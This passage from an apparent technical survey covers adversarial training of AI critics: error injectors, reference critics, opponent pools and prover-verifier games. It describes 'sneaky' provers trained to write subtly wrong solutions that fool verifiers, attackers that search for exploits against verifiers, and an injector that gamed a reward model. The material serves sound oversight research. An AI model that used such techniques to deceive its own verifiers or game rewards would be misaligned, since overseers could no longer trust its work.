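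One remedy is to show the error to a reference critic, a second critic that is stronger or better informed than the one in training. The injector's reward is then the reference critic's catch rate minus the trainee's. These illustrative figures show the reward for three changes to the jacket problem.

| Error | Reference catches | Trainee catches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − 20 = 600 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
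| Tax on the full price | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 9% tax where a hidden table gives 10% | 15% | 15% | 0 points |

In the last row, both critics flag the solution only as often as they flag correct work. If the reference critic flagged 40% of all solutions, the gap would be 25 points even though that critic was no better at detecting errors. The comparison must therefore subtract each critic's false-alarm rate from its catch rate.

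The idea comes from work on training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains an agent to navigate mazes that an adversary designs. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails can wall off the goal. PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for the antagonist's score minus the first agent's. If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero, so the adversary gets no reward.

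This difference approximates *regret*, which is how much better the best possible player would have done in the same maze. As the first agent learned, the adversary built mazes with longer paths. On Labyrinth, an unfamiliar hand-designed maze, PAIRED's agent succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for an agent trained against an adversary that was trained only to make it fail, and 0% for an agent trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

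Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average. This reduces noise in mazes, where an agent rarely reaches a distant goal by luck, but it would be a mistake to use it for critics. If both critics flag undetectable errors 15% of the time, at least one of the antagonist's four attempts will flag such an error 48% of the time, which produces a false gap of 33 percentage points. Comparing the two critics' average scores avoids this.

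PAIRED also trains the adversary and antagonist toward the same objective. In a critic contest, an injector and a reference critic trained together could develop a shared signal, such as an unusual phrase in every flawed step. The performance gap between the reference critic and the critic being trained would then reflect that signal rather than the difficulty of the error. Using a reference critic that doesn't learn from the injector's successes reduces this risk.

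### Gaps that never close

The trainee can learn from a gap only if it could close that gap. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it can't. A corridor ends in a fork, and the agent can't see which branch holds the goal. The correct branch gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing averages zero, while a player who knew the answer would get 1, so the agent's regret stays at 1 whatever it learns. Ordinary mazes in the same experiment give at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing forks, and the agent gets almost no practice with mazes it could learn to solve.

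The result was starker in a game with 64 levers, where the adversary could show or hide which lever was correct, and hiding it raised the stakes tenfold. Regret-based training concentrated almost entirely on cases where the correct lever was hidden, and the resulting agent did little better than guessing even when it was shown.

Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret. To address it, they first train the agent on the situations with the highest regret. They then exclude any that look the same to the agent as these and train it on the rest, while preserving what it learned before. In the lever game, the agent then always pulled the correct lever when it could see it. But they built these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason may be that earlier systems measured regret too imprecisely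 to maximize it consistently.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a related effect in simulated robot navigation. They scored each environment by the agent's failure rate, the same quantity as a plain reward for fooling a critic. This worked well when they removed all unsolvable environments beforehand, but poorly without that filter, because the score favoured unsolvable environments. Similarly, if a reliable test could filter out uncatchable errors, a plain reward for fooling the critic might be good enough.

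A reference critic with privileged information creates the same problem as the forked corridor. If only the reference critic can access the tax table, it catches the 9% error every time and the trainee never improves. The injector would then receive the maximum reward for an error the trainee can't learn from.

### SWE-growth: a frozen teacher for code repair

*SWE-growth* applies the gap to injected software bugs. Its student and a frozen teacher both try to repair the bugs, with the same tools and limits. The student and injector both start from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the default teacher is the somewhat stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The injector works from 101 resolved issues in real software projects.

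In an initial diagnosis, the researchers collected 63 groups of four student attempts, each group on one injected bug. In 47 groups every attempt failed, in 3 every attempt succeeded, and 13 were mixed. Under group scoring, the 50 groups with uniform results (79%) gave the student no training signal. The teacher might help because it solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts, and 9 of them at least twice.

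The other 30 may also have been solvable, since a teacher that repairs a bug 10% of the time would usually fail four times in a row. The teacher's successes did establish that at least 17 of the apparently hopeless tasks had a solution.

Some of those tasks were also within the student's reach. The researchers trained the student briefly on the teacher's successful repairs, then retested it on five tasks it had always failed. On three of them, it now succeeded in some attempts but not all.

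In the full method, if the student fails all four attempts at a task and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student learns to imitate the teacher's repairs. The updated student then tries the selected tasks again. A task goes on to reinforcement learning only if the student now succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and still succeeds less often than the teacher.

The injector receives a reward of 1 for a valid bug that qualifies for either kind of training and 0 for a valid bug that doesn't. The reward is -1 if the change stops the program from running or does catastrophic damage, and -0.4 if the program can still be evaluated but the change breaks the editing rules. The reward doesn't depend on how much more often the teacher repairs the bug than the student does. A bug that the teacher always repairs and the student never repairs gets the same reward as one that the teacher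 repairs three times and the student twice. This avoids pushing the injector towards the largest gaps, where the student has no successes of its own to learn from.

The table gives the percentage of real issues that each student resolved on the public set of SWE-bench Pro. The untrained student scored 27.7%. Round 0 follows a short warm-up on repairs by another model, Kimi K3.

| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
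|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only self-play | 28.2 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play plus teacher's repairs | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| SWE-growth | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |

The student-only version is the researchers' own implementation of Self-play SWE-RL. Adding the teacher's repairs to it accounts for 0.8 of the final 2.6-point difference. The other 1.8 points come from using the gap to choose tasks and reward the injector. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by a little over a point, and the training was very small in scale. In round 1 the student imitated 36 examples and then learned from nine mixed groups. The steady rise is encouraging, but establishing its size would require repeated training runs.

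### What the comparisons attribute to the gap

Two ablations tested whether the gap has to be remeasured as the student changes. In one, the researchers kept the task selection made before the student imitated the teacher but collected new attempts. The score fell from 30.2% to 28.7% in round 1 and from 31.7% to 31.0% in round 2. In the other, they measured the gap between two frozen models instead of between the teacher and the current student, and the scores were 28.2% in round 1 and 30.8% in round 2.

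In round 1, the frozen pair picked only 29% of the tasks that suited the current student, and 42% of its picks were unsuitable. As the trainee improved, a set of errors chosen to separate two fixed critics would presumably go out of date in the same way. The differences in round 2 are small enough to be noise.

Mixed results may matter more than the gap between teacher and student. Reinforcement learning on every mixed group, whether or not the teacher did better, gave 29.9% and 31.0%, close to the full method. Using only groups on which the student beat the teacher gave 28.1% and 29.8%. By round 2, skipping the imitation stage lowered the result by only 0.3 points. The teacher seems most useful early, when it can turn tasks the student always fails into tasks it sometimes solves.

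A teacher need not be stronger than the student overall. Another teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 192 of the 731 benchmark tasks, while the untrained student solved 199. On the 688 tasks that all the models completed, training with this weaker teacher raised the student's score from 195 to 208. The 208 included 25 tasks that neither original model had solved, though some of those may be luck. In a similar test with the stronger teacher, the student solved 65 tasks it had failed before training, but failed 44 it had solved.

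The strongest teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 51.2% of the benchmark, and its student scored 31.1%. The default teacher solved only 38.5%, but its student scored slightly higher, at 31.7%. What a teacher can do that the student can't may matter more than the teacher's average score.

The score levelled off at 32.0% with further rounds. Larger pools of 400 and 1,000 source issues raised the plateau to 32.6% and 33.3%. The limit therefore seems to depend partly on the variety of the source issues, which a better reward for the injector can't increase.

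Training also made the injector's bugs easier. The share that the student repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the share that the teacher always repaired rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. Judging by these percentages, the samples probably had only about 25 bugs each. Still, the injector seems to have learned to write bugs its teacher could repair, which is reasonable when most bugs are too hard. In an arms race, it would have learned to write increasingly subtle bugs instead.

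### Revising tasks until solvers disagree

*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap between solvers' results to revise tasks instead of rewarding the model that writes them. An authoring agent creates a command-line task, confirms that it can solve it, and gives it to other models. One version of the method keeps the task if a designated strong solver succeeds and a weak one fails. Another keeps it if some but not all of three different solvers succeed. Otherwise the agent studies the attempts, revises the task and tries again.

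Every task that entered the strong-and-weak version had already passed its validity checks, but only 19% met the target at the first trial, compared with 96% after revision. Some of that rise could be luck, because each solver makes only one attempt per trial and Meng and colleagues allow up to 50 trials. If both solvers succeed half the time, a task meets the target by chance in a quarter of trials, and at least once in ten trials 94% of the time.

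The tasks were still better for training. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on tasks from the strong-and-weak version scored 30.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It scored 29.2% when the training tasks were made using disagreement among three solvers, 24.0% with feedback from one solver, and 17.6% with validity checks alone.

The agent also looks for faults in a task based on which solvers succeed. If both solvers fail, it checks whether the task is solvable, clearly specified and correctly tested. If only the weak solver succeeds, it looks for leaked answers, randomness or misleading instructions. An injector's developer could apply the same rule, since a change that a weak critic flags and a strong one accepts may well not be an error.

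### From repairing bugs to detecting errors

SWE-growth and CalibForge train models to complete tasks, not to review other models' work, so their results support using a reference critic only by analogy. The main difference is that a teacher's repair shows the bug can be repaired if it passes sound tests, while a reference critic that flags a solution may have guessed. The reference critic's catches therefore need the same safeguards against lucky guesses as the trainee's.

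The two critics also need the same materials. SWE-growth gives the teacher and student the same task, tools and number of attempts, so the teacher's success shows that the available information was enough. If only the reference critic could run code or consult a document, that access might explain the gap between the two critics.

Under these conditions, the gap also offers some protection against harmless changes that a validator wrongly confirms as errors. A competent reference critic will accept such a change, so if the trainee accepts it too, the gap is zero. An injector rewarded only for fooling the trainee would receive the full reward.

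### When no stronger critic exists

A developer training the best available critic has no stronger critic to use as a reference. The weak-teacher result suggests trying a different critic of similar skill, which may catch errors that the trainee misses. The developer can also give the trainee more time to reason. If the trainee catches an error after an hour but not after a minute, the error is catchable, and training might teach the trainee to find it faster. Neither option can distinguish errors that are beyond all current critics from errors that no critic could ever catch.

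The developer knows better than any critic what the injector changed, but a reference critic given the full list of changes would flag every one of them, including harmless changes and the error in the hidden tax rate. Its catch rate would always be 100%, so the gap would equal the trainee's miss rate, which is the same as the plain fooling reward.

The list becomes useful if the informed critic must explain the error so that a second reader, without the list, can check the explanation against the question and the altered solution. For example, "The tax applies to the reduced price of 60" passes because the reader can find this in the question, while "The rate should be 10%" fails because nothing the reader can see supports it. In the factoring example, naming the hidden factor also passes, since the reader can confirm it by division. A passing explanation therefore shows that a critic could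 verify the error once someone pointed it out, but not that a critic could find it unaided.

Giving the reference critic the original text works better if the developer hides which version is the original. The critic gets both solutions in random order and has to pick the one with the error. It can compare them to find where they differ, but still has to judge which is correct. For a harmless change or a value from the hidden table, its accuracy should be no better than 50%. Differences in writing style could reveal the altered version, so the developer may need to replace the original step with a harmless rewrite.

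This comparison also removes the need to search for the error. That hardly matters for a twenty-step solution, where the trainee can examine every step, but it matters a great deal for a large software project. A developer could measure how much difficulty the search adds by revealing the location in stages, from the file to the function to the line, and recording when the critic first catches the error. Critiques that succeed with a hint could then serve as demonstrations for training the critic to work without one, much as the teacher's repairs do in SWE-growth. The developer would have to discard any critique that relies on the hint instead of the visible work, or the critic would learn to assert errors it had not found.

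## Training against past injectors as well as the current one

An injector's errors change as it learns, so a critic trained only on the latest ones may get worse at catching earlier kinds. The injector can then win by going back to those errors. An opponent pool guards against this by keeping earlier injectors, or the errors they wrote, so that the critic still trains on them.

### How a critic could forget

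Suppose an injector can make three kinds of error: an arithmetic slip, a misread condition or a wrong rule. The critic divides a fixed amount of effort among them. If it devotes a share *s* of its effort to one kind, it catches a fraction √*s* of those errors, so full effort catches all of them and an equal split catches 58% of each kind. In every round, the injector uses the kind that the current critic catches least often. If several kinds tie, it moves to the next one in the list. The critic then redivides its effort to catch as many of the errors in its training data as possible.

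If those data come only from the latest injector, the critic puts all its effort into one kind of error. If they come equally from every injector so far, the critic does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the square of each kind's share of the data. The table lists the critic's detection rates for arithmetic, condition and rule errors, in that order, after each round.

| Round | Injector's error | Trained on the latest injector (%) | Trained on all injectors so far (%) |
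|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | Condition | 0 / 100 / 0 | 71 / 71 / 0 |
| 3 | Rule | 0 / 0 / 100 | 58 / 58 / 58 |
| 4 | Arithmetic | 100 / 0 / 0 | 82 / 41 / 41 |
| 5 | Condition | 0 / 100 / 0 | 67 / 67 / 33 |
| 6 | Rule | 0 / 0 / 100 | 58 / 58 / 58 |

The critic trained on the latest injector cycles, like rock-paper-scissors players who each counter the other's last move. It looks perfect at the end of every round, then loses every contest at the start of the next. The critic trained on the whole history also has a weakest kind of error, but its detection rate for that kind is still 33% in round 5, 43% in round 8 and 47% in round 11. The tradeoff is that it detects the newest kind less well than the other critic.

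Game theorists call this fictitious play: each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Brown proposed it in 1951, and Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in any two-player game with finitely many moves where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The proof applies to the players' average play, not to their latest moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who responds to the opponent's average still plays a single move each time, and that move loses to its counter. A developer usually deploys only the last critic. That critic will be well balanced only if one model can spread its effort over all the kinds of error, as the critic in the example can.

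### Ways of drawing from a pool

The simplest rule is to select each of the *N* stored injectors with probability 1/*N*. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this can waste many contests on opponents that are now far too weak.

A common alternative draws the latest opponent with a fixed probability *a* and each older one with probability (1 − *a*)/(*N* − 1). *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses this rule for game characters. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in 20%. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), playing older versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program learns only the few tactics that beat its immediate predecessor.

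OpenAI Five gave each of its past versions a quality score, and versions with higher scores were drawn more often as opponents. Whenever the current version beat a past one, that opponent's score fell by 0.01/(*NP*), where *N* was the number of past versions and *P* was the chance of drawing that opponent. Because of the division by *P*, the scores of two opponents that always lost fell at the same average rate, even if one played much less often. Old opponents were therefore soon drawn rarely when the program was improving fast, and a wider range stayed in use when progress slowed.

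In 1997, Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame for evolutionary contests like those between sorting networks and test lists. It stores the best member of every generation, and new opponents face a sample of these stored members as well as their contemporaries. The hall of fame is a rule for what to store, so a developer can combine it with any rule for sampling from it.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, chose opponents according to recent results. It drew each stored opponent with probability proportional to *f*(*x*), where *x* is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two choices of *f*. The function (1 − *x*)ᵖ, with *p* above zero, favours opponents that usually beat the learner, and *x*(1 − *x*) favours opponents of similar strength.

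For a critic, *x* is the fraction of one stored injector's errors that it catches. The table shows how often each rule would draw each of three injectors, whose errors the critic catches 95%, 60% and 10% of the time.

| Rule | Caught 95% | Caught 60% | Caught 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − *x* | 4% | 30% | 67% |
| (1 − *x*)² | 0.3% | 16% | 83% |
| *x*(1 − *x*) | 13% | 64% | 24% |

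Weighting by results shifts training back toward injectors whose errors the critic has forgotten how to catch. If the detection rate on the easiest injector fell from 95% to 70%, the rule 1 − *x* would raise its share of the draws from 4% to 19%. But (1 − *x*)ᵖ has the same fault as a reward for every missed error, because it gives the most weight to an injector whose errors aren't real or can't be caught. In a game such as StarCraft, an opponent that always wins is still winning real games. The rule *x*(1 − *x*), which is also one of the rewards for intermediate difficulty, is safer for critics.

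### What pools did in games

Most tests of these rules use games and simulated sports, where the idea came from, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to race, wrestle and take penalty kicks. When two agents each trained only against the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was more stable when each agent faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. A pool of past opponents may therefore help prevent disengagement as well as forgetting, since a player that always loses to the current opponent can still win some contests against earlier versions.

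They trained sumo wrestling agents to find out how far back to draw opponents from. They picked each opponent at random from versions δ*v* to *v*, where *v* was the latest version and δ was between 0 and 1. The four resulting agents for each body then fought one another. The table gives their average results, and the remaining matches were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins / losses (%) | Ant wins / losses (%) |
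|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25 / 53 | 34 / 41 |
| Latest fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 40 / 40 | 36 / 42 |
| Latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63 / 17 | 36 / 41 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35 / 54 | 50 / 32 |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies. The four-legged ant did best when its opponents came from the whole history of versions. The humanoid did best with the latest half, and lost about as often with the whole history as with the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two differ because an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. If the same holds for critics, the oldest injectors are worth keeping only while their errors still take some effort to catch.

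Later work is just as mixed. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, performance levelled off when most opponents were recent, so the researchers drew more from older ones. But in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studies a card game, agents trained against their current selves won 4 to 6 percentage points more often against fixed opponents than agents trained against stored versions, at least with one learning algorithm. The paper's explanation is that the stored versions weakened the pressure to keep adapting.

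*Syllabus* (2024) found no difference among self-play, uniform sampling and prioritised sampling in a small game of laser tag. But it measured success against an opponent that moved at random, and a player could forget much of what it had learned without losing to such an opponent.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues used a pool in a contest much closer to critic training. Their verifier is a small critic that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Their prover, a much larger model, solves grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles, assigned at random. It should write correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role, and in both cases the verifier should rate them highly. The sneaky prover is an injector, although it writes a whole flawed solution instead of altering a correct one. The known final answer serves as the validator.

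Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its data come from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal shares for the earlier rounds and equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
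2. The prover trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. The round ends when its sneaky wrong solutions score as highly as its helpful correct ones.

At the start of the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the solutions in the verifier's training data carry over. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so the share from each earlier prover shrinks as new provers are added. If the untrained prover counts as one more equal source, the newest prover supplies half the data in round 1 and a sixth in round 5.

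Training compares each solution with others for the same problem by subtracting the batch's average verifier score from its own. If the difference is positive, the solution's reward is that amount when it suits the assigned role and the negative of that amount when it does not. Every other solution gets −1, so the reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of playing the role.

A second reward prioritised the role by giving a fixed penalty to any solution that did not suit it. It worked less well, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to succeed as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two roles apart throughout training with the second reward, which is consistent with this explanation. With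 the first reward, it could do so easily in round 0 but hardly at all in the last round.

### How the verifier and the sneaky prover changed

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but each round took more training steps than the last. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) attributes this slowdown to the pool, since a trick that worked in one round enters the verifier's data for the next. Training stops when the sneaky prover can no longer find a convincing wrong solution.

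The helpful and sneaky provers share weights, which could also have slowed the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role or sought only high scores, and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. The number of steps rose over five rounds. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

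Every verifier starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, so this gain must come from the changing data and not from extra training. But the experiment does not show that the old solutions were necessary, because Kirchner and colleagues report no comparison with a verifier trained only on the newest prover's solutions. They also tuned the mixing ratios at one verifier size according to whether robustness rose from round to round, so the rise at that size is partly a result of that tuning.

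Verifier size mattered too. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, robustness did not improve over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. This is worrying for methods such as SPC and APRM, whose injector and critic are the same size. However, Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the mixing ratios for the larger verifier, and they say that poor settings might explain the lack of improvement.

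The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky solution from round 1 calculates 5 × 9 as 36. The one from round 3 gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic is right, but one of the numbers it uses is wrong. GPT-4 also rated short portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the worst portion stayed clearly flawed while the average rating improved, which suggests that the flaws became more localised.

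The evidence that people also found the later errors harder to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have made them worse at spotting errors in the later rounds, although practice should have had the opposite effect.

### The cost in solver accuracy

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round and its solutions stayed easy to check. According to OpenAI, its accuracy improved about half as much as that of a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

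Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the original result as 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. In their own reproduction with open models, the prover rose from 9.6% to 22.3%, while training on correctness alone reached 57.0%, so the prover achieved only about 27% of the possible gain. Their reproduction differed from the original in several details, including the reinforcement-learning method and the verifier's loss.

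Kim and Lee's remedy is to separate solving from explaining. They train a solver for accuracy and freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, while a sneaky version of the translator writes arguments for wrong answers. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, nearly the same as the solver's own. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

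The helpful prover's lower accuracy matters to a developer who wants solutions that are easy to check, but not to one who only wants a critic and can discard the prover after training.

### Whether the pool itself helps a critic

Several critic-training systems keep training on errors from earlier injectors, but their published experiments do not isolate the effect of doing so. APRM mixes errors from past and current injectors to prevent forgetting, but its ablations remove other parts of the method. SPC pooled the data from two rounds, but its successful run also used an older critic as the opponent.

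Kim and Lee keep outputs from every round and give each round twice the weight of the one before. With eight rounds, the newest supplies about 50% of the data and the oldest about 0.4%, compared with 12.5% each under equal weighting. In their experiment, as in Kirchner and colleagues', the sneaky player needed more steps to succeed in the later of the two rounds they plot. Two very different mixtures therefore gave a similar pattern, but neither paper compares them.

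Studies of language models that play games or compete on answers are only loosely comparable. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that a model trained against fixed expert opponents did worse on unfamiliar games than one trained by self-play. This result supports letting opponents change, but it does not test whether keeping old ones helps.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared ways of choosing opponents from a pool of eight different models on mathematics problems. Moving gradually towards harder opponents scored 0.878, and always choosing the opponents with the largest skill difference scored 0.861, compared with 0.857 for training a single model. The gaps are small, the runs differed in length, and the pool held other models rather than earlier versions of the learner.

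It is also unclear how much critics forget. Pahwa and colleagues' critic improved against the original injector while training against an adapting one. Serious forgetting would have made it worse against the original, although an average improvement could hide a decline on one kind of error.

To test this directly, a developer could train two critics on the same number of errors, one using only the current injector and the other using a pool of current and past injectors. After every round, the developer would test both critics on fresh errors from each injector so far. A critic that had forgotten something would do worse on an old injector's errors than it once did. If neither critic got worse, the pool would be using up training data for little benefit.

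### What a pool costs

Old errors dilute the training signal once the critic has learned to catch them. Suppose the critic makes eight independent attempts at each error, and each attempt has a 60% chance of catching a new error and a 98% chance of catching an old one. About 98% of the new errors will then get both hits and misses, which makes them useful for training, but only 15% of the old ones will. If half the batch is old, 57% of the errors in it are useful. If a fifth is old, as in OpenAI Five's training, 82% are.

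Under group scoring, training against past injectors mostly wastes computation, because an old error that the critic always catches has no effect on the critic. If the critic starts to miss that kind of error, its results become mixed again and it resumes learning from such errors. Including a small share of old errors could therefore reveal forgetting with little computation.

A pool that keeps only text takes little storage. Kim and Lee generate solutions from the newest translators and reuse the saved outputs of the earlier ones. But a critic that sees the same errors repeatedly may memorise them. Producing new errors from an old injector requires keeping its weights and running it again. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, limits storage by keeping a fixed number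 of past versions and replacing some at random as new ones arrive.

The pool also keeps items that the validator wrongly confirmed as errors. A good critic rightly accepts most of these, which counts as a miss, so a rule that favours frequently missed items will keep selecting them. Rechecking frequently missed items before reusing them would reduce this, especially with a different validator.

A pool of past injectors can't supply a kind of error that none of them has found. Kirchner and colleagues also trained verifiers against a prover that had no assigned role and was trained only to get high scores, adding its solutions to the data after each round. The verifiers generally became harder for that prover to fool, but only sometimes became more resistant to attackers trained with other rewards.

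Training several injectors in parallel may widen the range. Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time could overfit to their own opponents and do poorly against opponents from a separate run. They trained three agents together, each facing current and past versions of all three. With the humanoid, the best of these agents clearly beat the best of three trained separately. With the ant, the two methods differed little, perhaps because separate runs had produced ants that behaved similarly.

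## Whether critics keep improving on natural errors

Developers want critics that find mistakes in real work, but the contest measures only how well the critic detects the current injector's errors. The detection rate stays flat whether the critic and the injector improve at the same pace or neither improves.

### Testing every critic against every injector

A developer can tell these cases apart by saving every version of the critic and a batch of errors from every version of the injector, then testing each critic on each batch. The table gives invented detection rates for three contests. In all of them, the critic catches 70% of the current injector's errors in every round.

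| Case | Critic version | Injector 0 (%) | Injector 1 (%) | Injector 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve | 0 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| | 1 | 85 | 70 | 58 |
| | 2 | 93 | 84 | 70 |
| Neither improves | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| | 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| | 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| They go in circles | 0 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| | 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| | 2 | 50 | 90 | 70 |

When both the critic and the injector improve, detection rates rise down every column, where successive critics are tested on one injector's errors, and fall along every row, where one critic is tested on successive injectors' errors. In the circular case, each new critic learns to catch the previous injector's errors but forgets older kinds, so its average detection rate stays at 70%.

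Filling in the grid takes little compute compared with training. Testing ten critics on 200 errors from each of ten injectors requires 20,000 verdicts. The developer should also measure each critic's false-alarm rate, because a critic that flags more of everything will score higher across its whole row.

### Natural errors and frozen injectors

A grid covers only planted errors, so both models could be getting better at mistakes that don't occur naturally. To check, the developer can test every critic on the same natural errors, mixed with correct work.

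Such a test has to be fairly large. With 200 errors, a detection rate of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points, which would hide a gain of one point per round. Testing both critics on the same errors helps, because only the errors they disagree on affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 errors, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, compared with 2 points if each critic is tested on a separate sample of 1,000.

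A critic may improve on natural errors just from seeing more examples, so even a clear gain doesn't show that the injector's learning caused it. The fairest control is a second critic trained against a frozen injector with the same total computation. The frozen-injector comparison by Pahwa and colleagues is useful for this reason.

### A critic tested on its own injector's errors

The Hide and Seek Game of Zou and colleagues trains a single model, Qwen3-4B, as both injector and critic for 600 steps. The injector writes a whole solution with a wrong final answer. The critic reads the solution alongside the reference answer and explains the mistake. A frozen model then uses the explanation to attempt a correction. The critic earns its reward mainly for judging the solution correctly, with extra credit if the correction works. The injector earns its reward mainly for giving a wrong answer, with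 extra credit if the critic and the correction fail.

To test the critic, the researchers had the trained model write flawed solutions to problems from three mathematics test sets. Five models then tried to correct them, once with their own diagnoses and once with the trained critic's. The untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded 42.4% of the time with its own diagnoses and 66.2% with the trained critic's. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.6% with its own diagnoses to 67.0% with the critic's.

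These gains provide little evidence about natural errors, because the model that diagnosed the errors had also written them. The critic can also tell that a solution is wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference. It might help the correction by repeating the reference answer, and the scores don't distinguish this from a real diagnosis. On 94 of the test problems, GPT-4o compared the trained critic's diagnoses with those of the untrained Qwen3-4B. It preferred the trained critic's in 22 cases and the untrained model's in 4, and rated the other 68 as ties.

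Zou and colleagues do not report scores during training or results for a critic trained against a frozen injector. They do show that the injector learned. The five models failed to correct 56.2% of its solutions, compared with 38.5% for an injector trained to fool an off-the-shelf reward model and 27.4% for one trained only to give wrong answers. The injector trained to fool the reward model included obvious mistakes or hints in 94.6% of its solutions, apparently because the reward model tended to give higher scores to answers containing admissions of error. Training against a critic avoided this in most cases.

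### Scores over two rounds

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores by round for the Critic-Discernment Game, in which the adversary invents false criticisms instead of planting errors. A prover solves a mathematics problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the solution is right, a misleading critic makes up a mistake. The prover isn't told which critic it faces and must either keep its solution or revise it.

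After each round, the researchers retrain all three original models on successful examples from that round and earlier ones. A misleading criticism counts as successful only if it makes the prover abandon a right answer in at least three of four attempts. The prover has to tell real mistakes from invented ones, much as a critic must to avoid false alarms.

The table gives the percentage of problems that two provers solved on their first attempt. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems.

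| Prover and test | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH500 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 56.1 |

The larger model gained almost nothing in round 1 and improved in round 2. Wang and colleagues think the misleading critic was too weak to teach the prover much until the critic had trained for a round. Results from a partial grid of prover and critic versions support this. The later prover did best against the earlier misleading critic, and the earlier prover did worst against the later one, as expected if both sides improve. But their explanation doesn't account for the fall in the smaller model's scores in round 2.

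They also tested the Llama model on natural errors. They collected its wrong solutions to problems it usually solves, had GPT-4o identify the first wrong step in each, and added correct steps for comparison. After both rounds, the model's accuracy at judging a step rose from 64.4% to 69.3% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500. They give no score after round 1, so the result doesn't show whether the second round helped.

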